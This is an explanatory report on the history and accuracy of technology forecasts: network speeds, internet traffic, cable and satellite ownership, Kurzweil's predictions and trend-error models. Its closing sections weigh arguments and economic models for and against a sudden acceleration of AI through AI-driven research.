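| Nomadic | 30–56 kb/s | 1–2 Mb/s | 10 Mb/s | 10 Gb/s | about 200 Mb/s |
| Wired office | 10 Mb/s | 100 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s | 1,000 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s |

IP Carrier (2014) judged the forecasts for 2009 about right for mobile, possibly too low for Wi-Fi and too high for the office. Since then all three have fallen behind the old rate of growth, the office network by a factor of a thousand. Most office workers would notice little benefit from a faster cable, and many now use Wi-Fi instead. Edholm had suggested that people might give up wires once they needed no more speed. His trend lines for mobile and nomadic speeds, when extended, also met around 2030. The two speeds are now close, but much lower than the extended lines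 showed.

IEEE Spectrum attributes the claim that network speeds double every 18 months to Hossein Eslambolchi of AT&T Labs, though people often credit Edholm. Eslambolchi's own example contradicts the claim. Home connections rose from 1,200 bits a second in 1980 to over a megabit a second in 2001, roughly a thousandfold. Doubling every 18 months would have multiplied their speed by about 16,000.

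### Predictions of collapse and of explosive growth

In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for office networks, predicted in the magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. One of his several reasons was limited capacity, and traffic was growing fast. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimate that the main American networks carried 16 terabytes in December 1994 and 1,500 in December 1996. Operators kept adding capacity, and the network as a whole survived despite serious failures, including a 19-hour breakdown at AOL, then the largest American provider.

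Others made the opposite mistake of treating those two years as normal. A US Commerce Department report of April 1998 credited UUNET, one of the largest network operators, with an estimate that traffic was doubling every 100 days, according to a message reproduced by Mauch (2010). The internet pioneer Vint Cerf had already given more accurate figures in an email of November 1997, preserved on a page at Columbia University. He wrote that traffic on his company's network was growing by 100 per cent a year, after 500 per cent the year before.

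In *Internet growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko used simple arithmetic to test an even faster version of the claim, that traffic doubled every three months. At that rate, traffic would grow 16-fold each year, or almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Even with 500 million internet users, each would then account for about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most people had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

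Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that traffic had roughly doubled each year since 1997, as it had in the early 1990s. They count annual growth of anywhere from 70 to 150 per cent as doubling, because most operators kept their figures private. Traffic on the main American networks grew between 13-fold and 23-fold from December 1996 to December 2000, whereas doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by about 25,000.

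The claim survived partly because people confused traffic with capacity. As Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, explains, UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, and only on their own network. Even that was hard to believe. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, takes the company's statement that it had enough high-speed line to circle the earth ten times, about 250,000 miles, and works backwards at its claimed eightfold yearly growth. That leaves about one mile at the end of 1994. (Odlyzko counts seven years of growth instead of six and gets an eighth of a mile.)

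New capacity also filled up more slowly than people thought. When Britain's academic network doubled its link to the United States in 1998, traffic rose by less than a third, according to the network's own statistics, although it announced "brisk" use of the new line.

Investors paid for far more cable than was needed. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecommunications crash of 2000 to the discovery of this excess capacity, both built and under construction. The boom is visible in AI Impacts' Atlantic record, where capacity grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for about 15 years. Neither change produced a ten-year jump, so a record without such jumps can still include a boom that ruined many investors.

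Coffman and Odlyzko forecast that traffic might keep doubling every year until 2010. Cisco, which makes network equipment, later estimated world traffic for each year, and its figures, reproduced in *Internet traffic*, rise from 84 petabytes (thousand terabytes) a month in 2000 to 1,477 in 2004, almost exactly doubling each year. Growth then slowed, and in 2016 Physics Today's *Internet data growth faces larger bandwidth bottlenecks* put it at about 22 per cent a year. Coffman and Odlyzko were wrong to doubt that streaming would ever dominate, since video now makes up most internet traffic.

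Cisco's forecasts were also accurate for total traffic but less so for mobile. In June 2008 it predicted that worldwide traffic would reach about 44 exabytes (44 million terabytes) a month in 2012, and it later estimated the actual figure at 43.6. In early 2012 it predicted 10.8 exabytes a month of mobile data in 2016, but later estimated 7.2. Both comparisons rely on Cisco's own estimates, and Cisco sells network equipment, so it benefits when customers expect heavy traffic.

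### Many kinds of connection

Internet connections have become more varied since most homes used a telephone modem. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fibre accounted for about 45 per cent of fixed broadband subscriptions in mid-2024. Television cable accounted for somewhat under 30 per cent and telephone wire for about a sixth, and fixed radio links and satellites made up most of the rest. Fibre is gaining share from telephone wire and cable, so fixed lines may become less varied over the next decade.

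In 2024 there were about 95 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people worldwide and only 19 fixed ones, according to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications. Fixed lines still carried more than 80 per cent of the data. Wi-Fi lets phones and laptops share those lines, and its industry association counts more than 20 billion Wi-Fi devices in use. Mobile, Wi-Fi and fibre therefore work together more than they compete. For example, a film watched on a phone at home usually reaches the house by fibre or cable and the phone by Wi-Fi.

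### Who owns the traffic, the cables and the satellites?

Much of the internet's traffic comes from a few companies. Sandvine, which sells traffic-management equipment, estimated that Google, Netflix, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft together accounted for 57 per cent of traffic in 2021 and 48 per cent in 2022.

Control of undersea cables has changed even more. Groups of telephone companies used to build most of them and sell capacity to everyone else. The research firm TeleGeography estimates that content and cloud companies used less than a tenth of international capacity around 2010 and about three-quarters by the early 2020s. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon accounted for most of the later share. These companies carry huge amounts of data between their own data centres, so owning a cable can cost them less than renting capacity on one. They own some cables outright, co-own others and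 lease capacity on the rest, so their share of use is larger than their share of ownership.

Their money has also paid for new routes, which makes the network less dependent on any single cable. It is uncertain whether AI will increase their share. In *Connecting the AI Revolution*, written for TeleGeography, Mauldin (2026) says there is no simple answer yet to how AI will affect long-term demand for long-distance capacity.

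Ownership of cables was already concentrated in the early 1890s, when British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea telegraph lines. Two months after the Atlantic cable of 1866 opened, the American magazine The Nation expected large industrial combinations and managerial bureaucracies to follow, as its article *The Transatlantic Telegraph Will Concentrate Money and Power* recounts.

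Satellite ownership is now about as concentrated as ownership of those telegraph lines was. At the start of 2026, SpaceX's internet service, Starlink, had more than 9,000 of the roughly 14,000 working satellites, or about 65 per cent. That share alone gives a concentration index of over 4,200. Most of the others are used for other purposes, such as photography and navigation, so Starlink's share of internet satellites is even higher. OneWeb, the next largest, has about 650, and Amazon had launched about 200. But Starlink had only about 10 million customers early in 2026, compared with roughly 1.5 billion fixed broadband subscriptions worldwide. It competes with fibre or cable in most cities, though it is often the only fast connection on ships and remote farms.

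## How accurate have long-range forecasts of computing been?

Ray Kurzweil has published more dated forecasts of computing than almost anyone else. Assessments of his accuracy range from 86 per cent, by Kurzweil himself, to 7 per cent, by the software engineer Dan Luu.

### Six gradings of one forecaster

The two scores cover different lists of forecasts. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 statements about 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He called 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that he expected the forecast to come true within a year or two. The 86 per cent combines the correct and essentially correct groups.

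Luu graded a Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure. The list includes forecasts for 1985, the early 2000s, 2009, 2010 and 2019. Luu left out those he considered too vague or could not check, and found 4 of the other 59 true. Adding three arguable cases and counting them as true would raise the total to 7 of 62, or 11 per cent.

Even the number of forecasts in a book depends on how they are counted. Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had counted only 108 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and placed 102 of them in his two highest categories for accuracy, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010).

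Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, each working through the statements in a different random order (Armstrong, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*). Their grades were 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, from a website where volunteers earned points, graded more harshly, with 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false.

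Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's forecasts for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 assessors. The results were 12 per cent true, 12 weakly true, 10 undecided, 15 weakly false and 52 false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Grader | Forecasts for | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
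| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

("Right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true". Any remainder was partly right or undecided.)

Luu objects that Armstrong's percentages pool all the grades, even though assessors could skip statements. If one first averages the grades for each statement, only 3 of the 105 statements for 2019 round to "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle, so the share that rounds to "false" also drops, from 52 to about 30 per cent. Skipping can't have mattered much for 2019, because 24 of the 34 assessors graded everything. Skipping is a bigger problem for 2009, where most volunteers graded fewer than half the statements.

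It is also unclear how difficult the forecasts were. The prediction for 2019 that assessors rated closest to true was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. The few forecasts that Luu judged successful include one that the world economy would keep growing. Armstrong thinks that even 30 per cent accuracy is much better than chance, but nobody has measured what a well-informed person would have scored on the same questions in 1999.

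### How one statement can pass or fail

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from a ring, pin or credit card to a thin book. He grades this "essentially correct", citing electronic book readers, a computer worn on the wrist and the iPod nano, a music player not much larger than a credit card. The Wikipedia list shortened the forecast to say that people use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this version false because all four sizes had to exist for it to be true, and only the book-sized computers did.

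A third person grading the forecast could divide the sentence into four statements, one for each size, and on Luu's facts one of the four would be right. The same forecast can therefore score 100, 0 or 25 per cent, depending on the grader. Graders could also disagree about whether an iPod nano is the size of a credit card.

Splitting a forecast into parts can also add easy successes. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so the forecast scored 50 per cent even though its only interesting part was wrong.

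Whether a technology is "common" is similarly disputed. Kurzweil stood by his claim that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, were in common use in 2009, because makers of image sensors and some other components used them. IEEE Spectrum called them a niche product and cited a 2008 market survey's forecast that they would reach only about 6 per cent of the non-memory chip market by 2015. Kurzweil's own essay includes a similar estimate. He also counts "most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He suggests counting each processor core separately when judging his forecast that people would have at least a dozen computers on or around their bodies.

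Other futurists grade themselves generously too. Andy Hines reviewed forecasts he had helped to make in the 1990s and found 66 per cent correct and 22 per cent essentially correct, according to his post *more on technological forecasting accuracy*. Luu mentions another futurist who gave himself five out of ten, while most readers who discussed his predictions online gave him zero or one.

### Futurists and insiders

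Luu wanted to know which forecasting methods work, so he began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists rather than choosing forecasters himself. Nobody on it did well. Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent on roughly the first half of his book *Visions* (1997). Three others had no correct forecasts, though they had made few that Luu could grade. Most of Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's forecasts were too vague to score.

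Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists, and he rejected some of Kurzweil's forecasts as preposterous. He also realised that Moore's law would run into trouble, which many other forecasters missed. But he expected computers based on light, molecules or DNA to replace the microprocessor by 2020.

Luu compared the futurists with people inside the technology industry. In 2004 Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and then Google, made nine gradable predictions, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scores them 4.5 out of 9 by the strict standard he used for the futurists, and 7 or 8 out of 9 if he gives credit for the right direction. Yegge's largest miss was predicting that languages descended from Lisp, one of the oldest programming languages, would take over. Yegge thought readers had scored him too kindly.

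Luu was even more impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, including *Road Kill on the Information Highway* by Nathan Myhrvold and *The Internet Tidal Wave* by Bill Gates. Microsoft's leaders expected the web browser to become a platform for software, as Windows was, and possibly a more important one. They were right, and they also foresaw how Microsoft could lose control of the market as a result. But the memos rarely gave dates, so Luu could not score them as he had scored the futurists.

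He attributes the difference to detailed knowledge. In his view, the futurists applied one or two large ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. Around 2000, for example, semiconductor engineers already expected that shrinking transistors would stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and universities taught this to undergraduates. Kurzweil forecast accelerating growth by extrapolating from the past trend without examining the mechanism behind it.

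Luu admits that he chose the insiders from memory because he already knew they had been accurate. This makes the comparison much weaker, since some insiders are bound to look good in hindsight. He argues that Yegge was not merely lucky, because his predictions kept coming true after Luu first noticed them. But nine predictions is a small sample, and most of them covered a shorter period than Kurzweil's. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, was also an insider, but he wrongly said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

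### What the academic reviews found

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel to judge the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The panel found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had, while no other field reached 50 per cent.

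Kahn and Wiener expected home computers, widespread use of computers in business, and perhaps two-way pocket telephones. They also expected programmed dreams, human hibernation lasting months or years, and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Albright attributed the success in computing to long, steady trends in capability and cost. However, the 80 per cent figure comes from a fairly small part of the list, and the 33-year window made the timing easy to get right. The forecasts also seldom gave quantities that a panel could check.

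*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye and colleagues, compared a much broader collection from many sources. Of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts did better than longer-range ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Expert judgement produced the largest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, though the reason was not clear from the data.

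Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) reviewed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their expert assessors rated the forecasts' overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. The sample was narrower than Fye's, and most of the forecasters were specialists writing about their own field, which may help explain why they did so much better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list.

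All three reviews therefore suggest that computing is easier to forecast than other technology. But they can't show how much skill the forecasts took, because they had no simple forecast to compare with the experts' forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser raised this problem in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He added that most old forecasts were too imprecise to judge and gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a wrong forecast was made confidently or was only a tentative guess.

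The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from experts and found that their accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Luu thinks that forecasting progress in computers is easier because it often means judging whether an existing trend will continue. In 1980, someone could reasonably expect computers to keep getting smaller and faster, whereas a popular uprising may depend on a series of coincidences.

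### Why errors grow with the horizon

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016) gives a way to calculate the expected size of the error in a trend forecast. The paper models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks persist, so an unusually large fall in cost one year lowers the cost in every later year.

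Let y be the natural logarithm of cost, μ the drift and K the typical size of a yearly shock (its standard deviation). Then

next year's y = this year's y + μ + shock

A forecaster does not know μ and has to estimate it by averaging the yearly changes over the last m years. This average equals μ plus the average of m past shocks. To look τ years ahead, the forecaster multiplies it by τ, which also multiplies the mistake in it by τ. The error of the forecast is therefore

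(sum of τ future shocks) − (τ/m) × (sum of m past shocks)

If the shocks are independent, their variances add up. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so each shock contributes K². The future shocks give τK². The past shocks give (τ/m)² × mK², or τ²K²/m. The standard error is the square root of the total:

standard error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. At long horizons, the error in estimating the drift matters more, because its contribution grows with the square of τ.

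Suppose K is 0.2, meaning that costs typically end a year about 20 per cent above or below the trend. With ten years of data and a ten-year forecast, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/10), or 0.8, and the standard error is about 0.89. Since y is a logarithm, this corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 in the cost itself. The actual cost therefore has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between the forecast divided by 2.4 and the forecast multiplied by 2.4.

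| Years ahead | Standard error of log cost | Factor in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 2.19 | 8.9 |

More data helps only up to a point, because nobody can know future shocks. Forty years of data would reduce the factor for a ten-year forecast from 2.4 to 2.0.

In this model, the same error in cost also produces a larger error in the date when the trend is slower. If a cost of 100 dollars has a drift of −0.3 a year (a fall of about 26 per cent), the forecast for ten years later is 5 dollars, with a likely range of 2 to 12 dollars. Either end of that range is an error of 0.89 in the natural log of cost, which equals about three years of progress. If the cost falls by only 5 per cent a year, the same error equals about 17 years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster progress also tend to have larger shocks,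 so their real advantage in forecasting dates is smaller than in this example.

### Testing the model

Farmer and Lafond collected historical costs for 66 technologies, including computer hardware, chemicals and energy, and kept the 53 that showed clear improvement. From each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using the rate of cost change over the previous five years. After they adjusted for the size of each technology's shocks, the thousands of forecast errors followed nearly the same distribution.

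The simplest version of the model underestimated forecast errors because real shocks tend to persist. A year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond matched the observed errors better by letting 63 per cent of each shock carry over into the next year. This raises the likely error in the ten-year example from a factor of 2.4 to about 3.3.

The selection of technologies probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. A forecaster in 1990 could not have known which technologies would keep improving or which would still have usable price records decades later. The model also uses a constant drift. Kryder's projection for hard disks was off by a factor of about 20 over eleven years. Ordinary shocks would not easily explain an error that large, which suggests that the trend itself had changed.

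Lafond and colleagues (2018) extended the method to experience curves, which relate cost to the total number of units made rather than to time. In tests on 51 products and technologies, the predicted errors again matched the actual ones reasonably well. The two methods often give similar forecasts because, when production grows exponentially, a cost that falls with production also falls exponentially over time.

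In a harder test, Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts from such models and from experts with the average costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models' ranges included the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. But both underestimated progress in almost every case, probably because government policies and growing markets had changed the trend. This is good evidence for using a model and a wide range, but weaker evidence about computing, where forecasters have often overestimated progress.

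### Trends, products, uses and dates

Forecasts of trends have held up best, especially when they covered ten years or less and gave a range that reflected the forecaster's uncertainty. A trend forecast can be useful even when the predicted figure is far off. Kurzweil expected the best supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. The fastest one that year managed about 2 quadrillion, roughly a tenth of his forecast, but IBM's Sequoia reached about 20 quadrillion three years later, in 2012. These figures are consistent both with one critic's description of the forecast as "wildly, laughably wrong" and with Kurzweil's view that it was off by a few years.

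Kurzweil did worse over twenty years. He expected a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money (about $6,100 in 2019) to perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2019. Five of Nvidia's best gaming graphics cards cost about that much, and together they performed about 0.07 quadrillion a second at ordinary precision and 2.3 quadrillion at the lowest. His forecast was therefore between 9 and 300 times too high, depending on the precision. Luu declined to grade it because Kurzweil had not said what kind of calculation he meant.

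Forecasts of general kinds of products, such as Kahn and Wiener's pocket telephone, have also been fairly accurate. Predicting which version of a product will win is much harder. Kurzweil himself says he cannot predict which company, project or technical standard will succeed.

Uses are harder to predict, because a forecaster can be right about a trend and still draw the wrong conclusion about what people will do. Dixon was roughly right in 1998 that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread quickly. The IBM researchers were right that phones would hold a terabyte, but wrong that people would use them as their main computers at a desk. Kurzweil's worst results for 2019 were also about uses. All 34 assessors agreed on only five statements, which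 they judged false, and all five were about lifelike virtual contact with other people.

Exact dates are the least reliable part of a forecast, even from people who control the product, as the repeated delays to heat-assisted disk drives show. Some of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019, such as translating speech by phone and talking to a computer in ordinary language, describe 2026 much better than the years he chose. Armstrong has suggested grading the 2019 forecasts again in 2029 and 2039. Most should be true by 2029 if Kurzweil is ten years early, or by 2039 if change takes twice as long as he expects.

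## Why might AI advance suddenly, and what speaks against it?

Most arguments for a sudden advance start from the possibility that AI will help to build better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects this passage with the present debate.

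Good's conclusion follows only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down. For decades people argued about that balance mostly by analogy. More recently, economists and forecasters have tried to calculate it, and AI companies have begun to release figures from their own laboratories.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the apes

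In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that people had improved their tools, knowledge and institutions while their brains hardly changed, whereas an AI could redesign itself and then use the better version to redesign itself again. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was only 1.0006 times as large as the one before, but the generations followed each other so quickly that the reaction doubled every two minutes. The reaction would have died out if that factor had been slightly below 1.

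Yudkowsky also appealed to evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. He inferred that modest changes in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it can do, so AI might go from well below human ability to well above it with little warning.

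Hanson explained the same history differently. He argued that people overtook the other apes when they became able to copy from each other, which let useful knowledge build up over generations. On this view, a capable mind is mostly a large stock of knowledge and methods that each help a little. AI developers would build up their stock in the same way, so a project that relied on its own discoveries would have to improve faster than the rest of the world combined to get ahead.

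A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible fits Hanson's description. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4 per cent each. But the contest has a fixed target and concerns one small model, so it was very unlikely to reveal a design with new kinds of ability.

### Is there a threshold at human level?

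In its 2018 review *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts examined eleven arguments for expecting a jump when AI reaches human level. It found none of them convincing but called the question open.

Its answer to the argument from apes is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering. On that measure, early humans were not obviously far ahead of other apes. If evolution had been selecting for technology all along, it could probably have produced chimpanzee-sized brains only somewhat worse at technology than ours. AI developers do aim at useful abilities all along, so they should find the intermediate stages.

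Another argument is that once one human-level AI exists, its owners can quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of almost all software. A better audio player can spread to every computer at once, but it replaces a slightly worse player on each of them. So copying can enlarge a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

Third, AI might advance suddenly because its abilities develop unevenly. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough in every respect to replace a driver, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, and bicycle safety would jump when such cars became common. But people can usually use a machine's best skill earlier, as drivers already do with satellite navigation. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't always work, since a human driver cannot use a computer's reaction speed.

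Usefulness may also have thresholds, such as the range an aeroplane needs to cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump while value for money rose smoothly. Nuclear weapons provide some support for this, since they brought a jump in power per kilogram but no clear jump in power per dollar.

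Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds a statistical reason to expect gradual progress. General ability depends on solving many sub-problems, so a breakthrough in one raises it only a little. If ability were the geometric average of 100 equally important skills, a tenfold advance in one skill would raise the average by about 2 per cent. The argument is much weaker if a single method underlies all the skills, because a better method could then improve them all together, and large language models do use much the same method for many tasks.

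Google DeepMind expects no large jump in AI's abilities without a large increase in computing power or research effort, but if AI itself supplies the research effort, a great deal of continuous progress could fit into a short time. AI Impacts likewise notes that a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look like one to people living through it.

### Christiano's test and Davidson's three years

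Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year, so even very fast continuous growth can count as slow. Suppose output has been doubling every 23 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the last: 11.5 years, then 5.8, 2.9, 1.4 and 0.7. Growth would rise from 3 per cent a year to more than 100 per cent in little over twenty years, and the takeoff would still be slow. On a smooth path of this kind, the takeoff is slow if each doubling takes at least a quarter of the time of the previous one. It is fast if growth stays near 3 per cent until the year in which output doubles.

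Christiano expects a slow takeoff because companies would profit from selling a weaker version of any very powerful AI as soon as they could make one. He measures takeoff speed by economic growth, so nobody has to agree on what "human-level" means. But growth depends on how quickly the economy takes up new technology, so a fast advance inside a laboratory may not show up in the growth figures in time.

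In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures AI's abilities instead of their economic effects. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it, and that AI far beyond human ability would arrive 1 to 12 months later.

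Davidson's model, which Scott Alexander explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks AI systems by effective compute, the number of calculations used to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. Davidson thought that going from AI that can do 20 per cent of work to AI that can do all of it would take between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute, most likely around 10,000 times. Investors would pay for some of the increase once they saw what AI could do, and AI would provide more by improving software and chips.

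One of Davidson's rough calculations shows how strong this feedback could be. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. He allowed for a hundredfold increase in difficulty by the time AI matches people, which makes 4 million years of work. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By his figures, a tenth of the computers that trained the first human-level AI could run about 100 million copies, which would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks. (Davidson gives about a month.)

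The full model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, many of them guesses. Alexander found that changing most of them moved the date of takeoff but did not remove the acceleration, although the model's own "conservative" settings did. Some of the model's dates now look wrong. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's potential around 2034, which already seemed far too late to Alexander when he wrote about the report.

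### When does each improvement come sooner than the last?

In 2025 the research group Forethought published a simpler model of research feedback by Davidson and Daniel Eth. In the model, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as efficient.

To double efficiency once, researchers must multiply the total of past research by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research each month. So

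time for this doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so the time per doubling stays the same. Progress speeds up if r is higher, because the research the chips can do grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if r is lower. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

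| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | about 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 7 years | 27 years |

If r stayed at 1.5, efficiency would become infinite after about 29 months, so r must fall at some point as software approaches physical limits. Even if r is below 1, the first AI able to do all the research could bring a burst of progress, because its owners could suddenly run many copies of it.

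Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. They take efficiency and inputs to have each tripled every year, which gives an r of 1. But they also cite estimates of efficiency growth from 2.5-fold a year to tenfold for frontier models. If research inputs still triple each year, r would be between about 0.8 and 2.1. Research inputs may now be growing faster, which would lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

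AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also work out how helpful it must be for progress to speed up without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. One more point on the index takes about 15 per cent more software efficiency. If r is 1, an AI one point better must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive to keep the acceleration going. (*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same kind of boundary as a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease.)

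So far the gain seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no advantage in February 2025, productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point. The survey is self-reported and very likely too favourable, as Cunningham and colleagues say. But the threshold is uncertain too. If r were 2.1, it would be only about 7 per cent, which is less than the survey figure. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as AI becomes able to do more of the work.

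### Chips, slow steps and harder ideas

The r model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went on experiments rather than final training runs.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a parameter called ρ. Davidson set it at −0.5 in his 2023 model. If research depends equally on labour L and computing power K, then

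research output = (½L^(−0.5) + ½K^(−0.5))^(−2)

If labour and computing power both start at 1 and computing power stays there, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies output by only 3.3, and no amount of labour can multiply it by more than 4. If ρ were 0, the same increase in labour would multiply output by 10, and output would have no upper limit. Cunningham and colleagues report only one attempt to measure ρ for AI research, and it was inconclusive.

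One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. The result is self-reported, and it covers only single decisions, so it doesn't show how much computing power such a model would save over a whole project.

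A related objection is that many software improvements help only very large models, so they would lose their value if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues report good evidence that past improvements were of this kind. But they add that researchers may have looked for these because they expected ever larger computers, and might find other kinds if they had to.

Even with enough chips, the slowest step can limit the whole process. If coding takes 60 per cent of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the job takes 0.4 + 0.6/8, or 0.475, of the time it took before. The researcher is then about 2.1 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only 2.5 times as fast. At Anthropic, the slowest step is now human review of code that Claude has written, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

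The usual reply is that AI can take over the slow step next. This may work for code review, which is fairly similar to coding, but less well for choosing which problems to work on. Some gains also run out. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, and Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause temporary "growth spurts".

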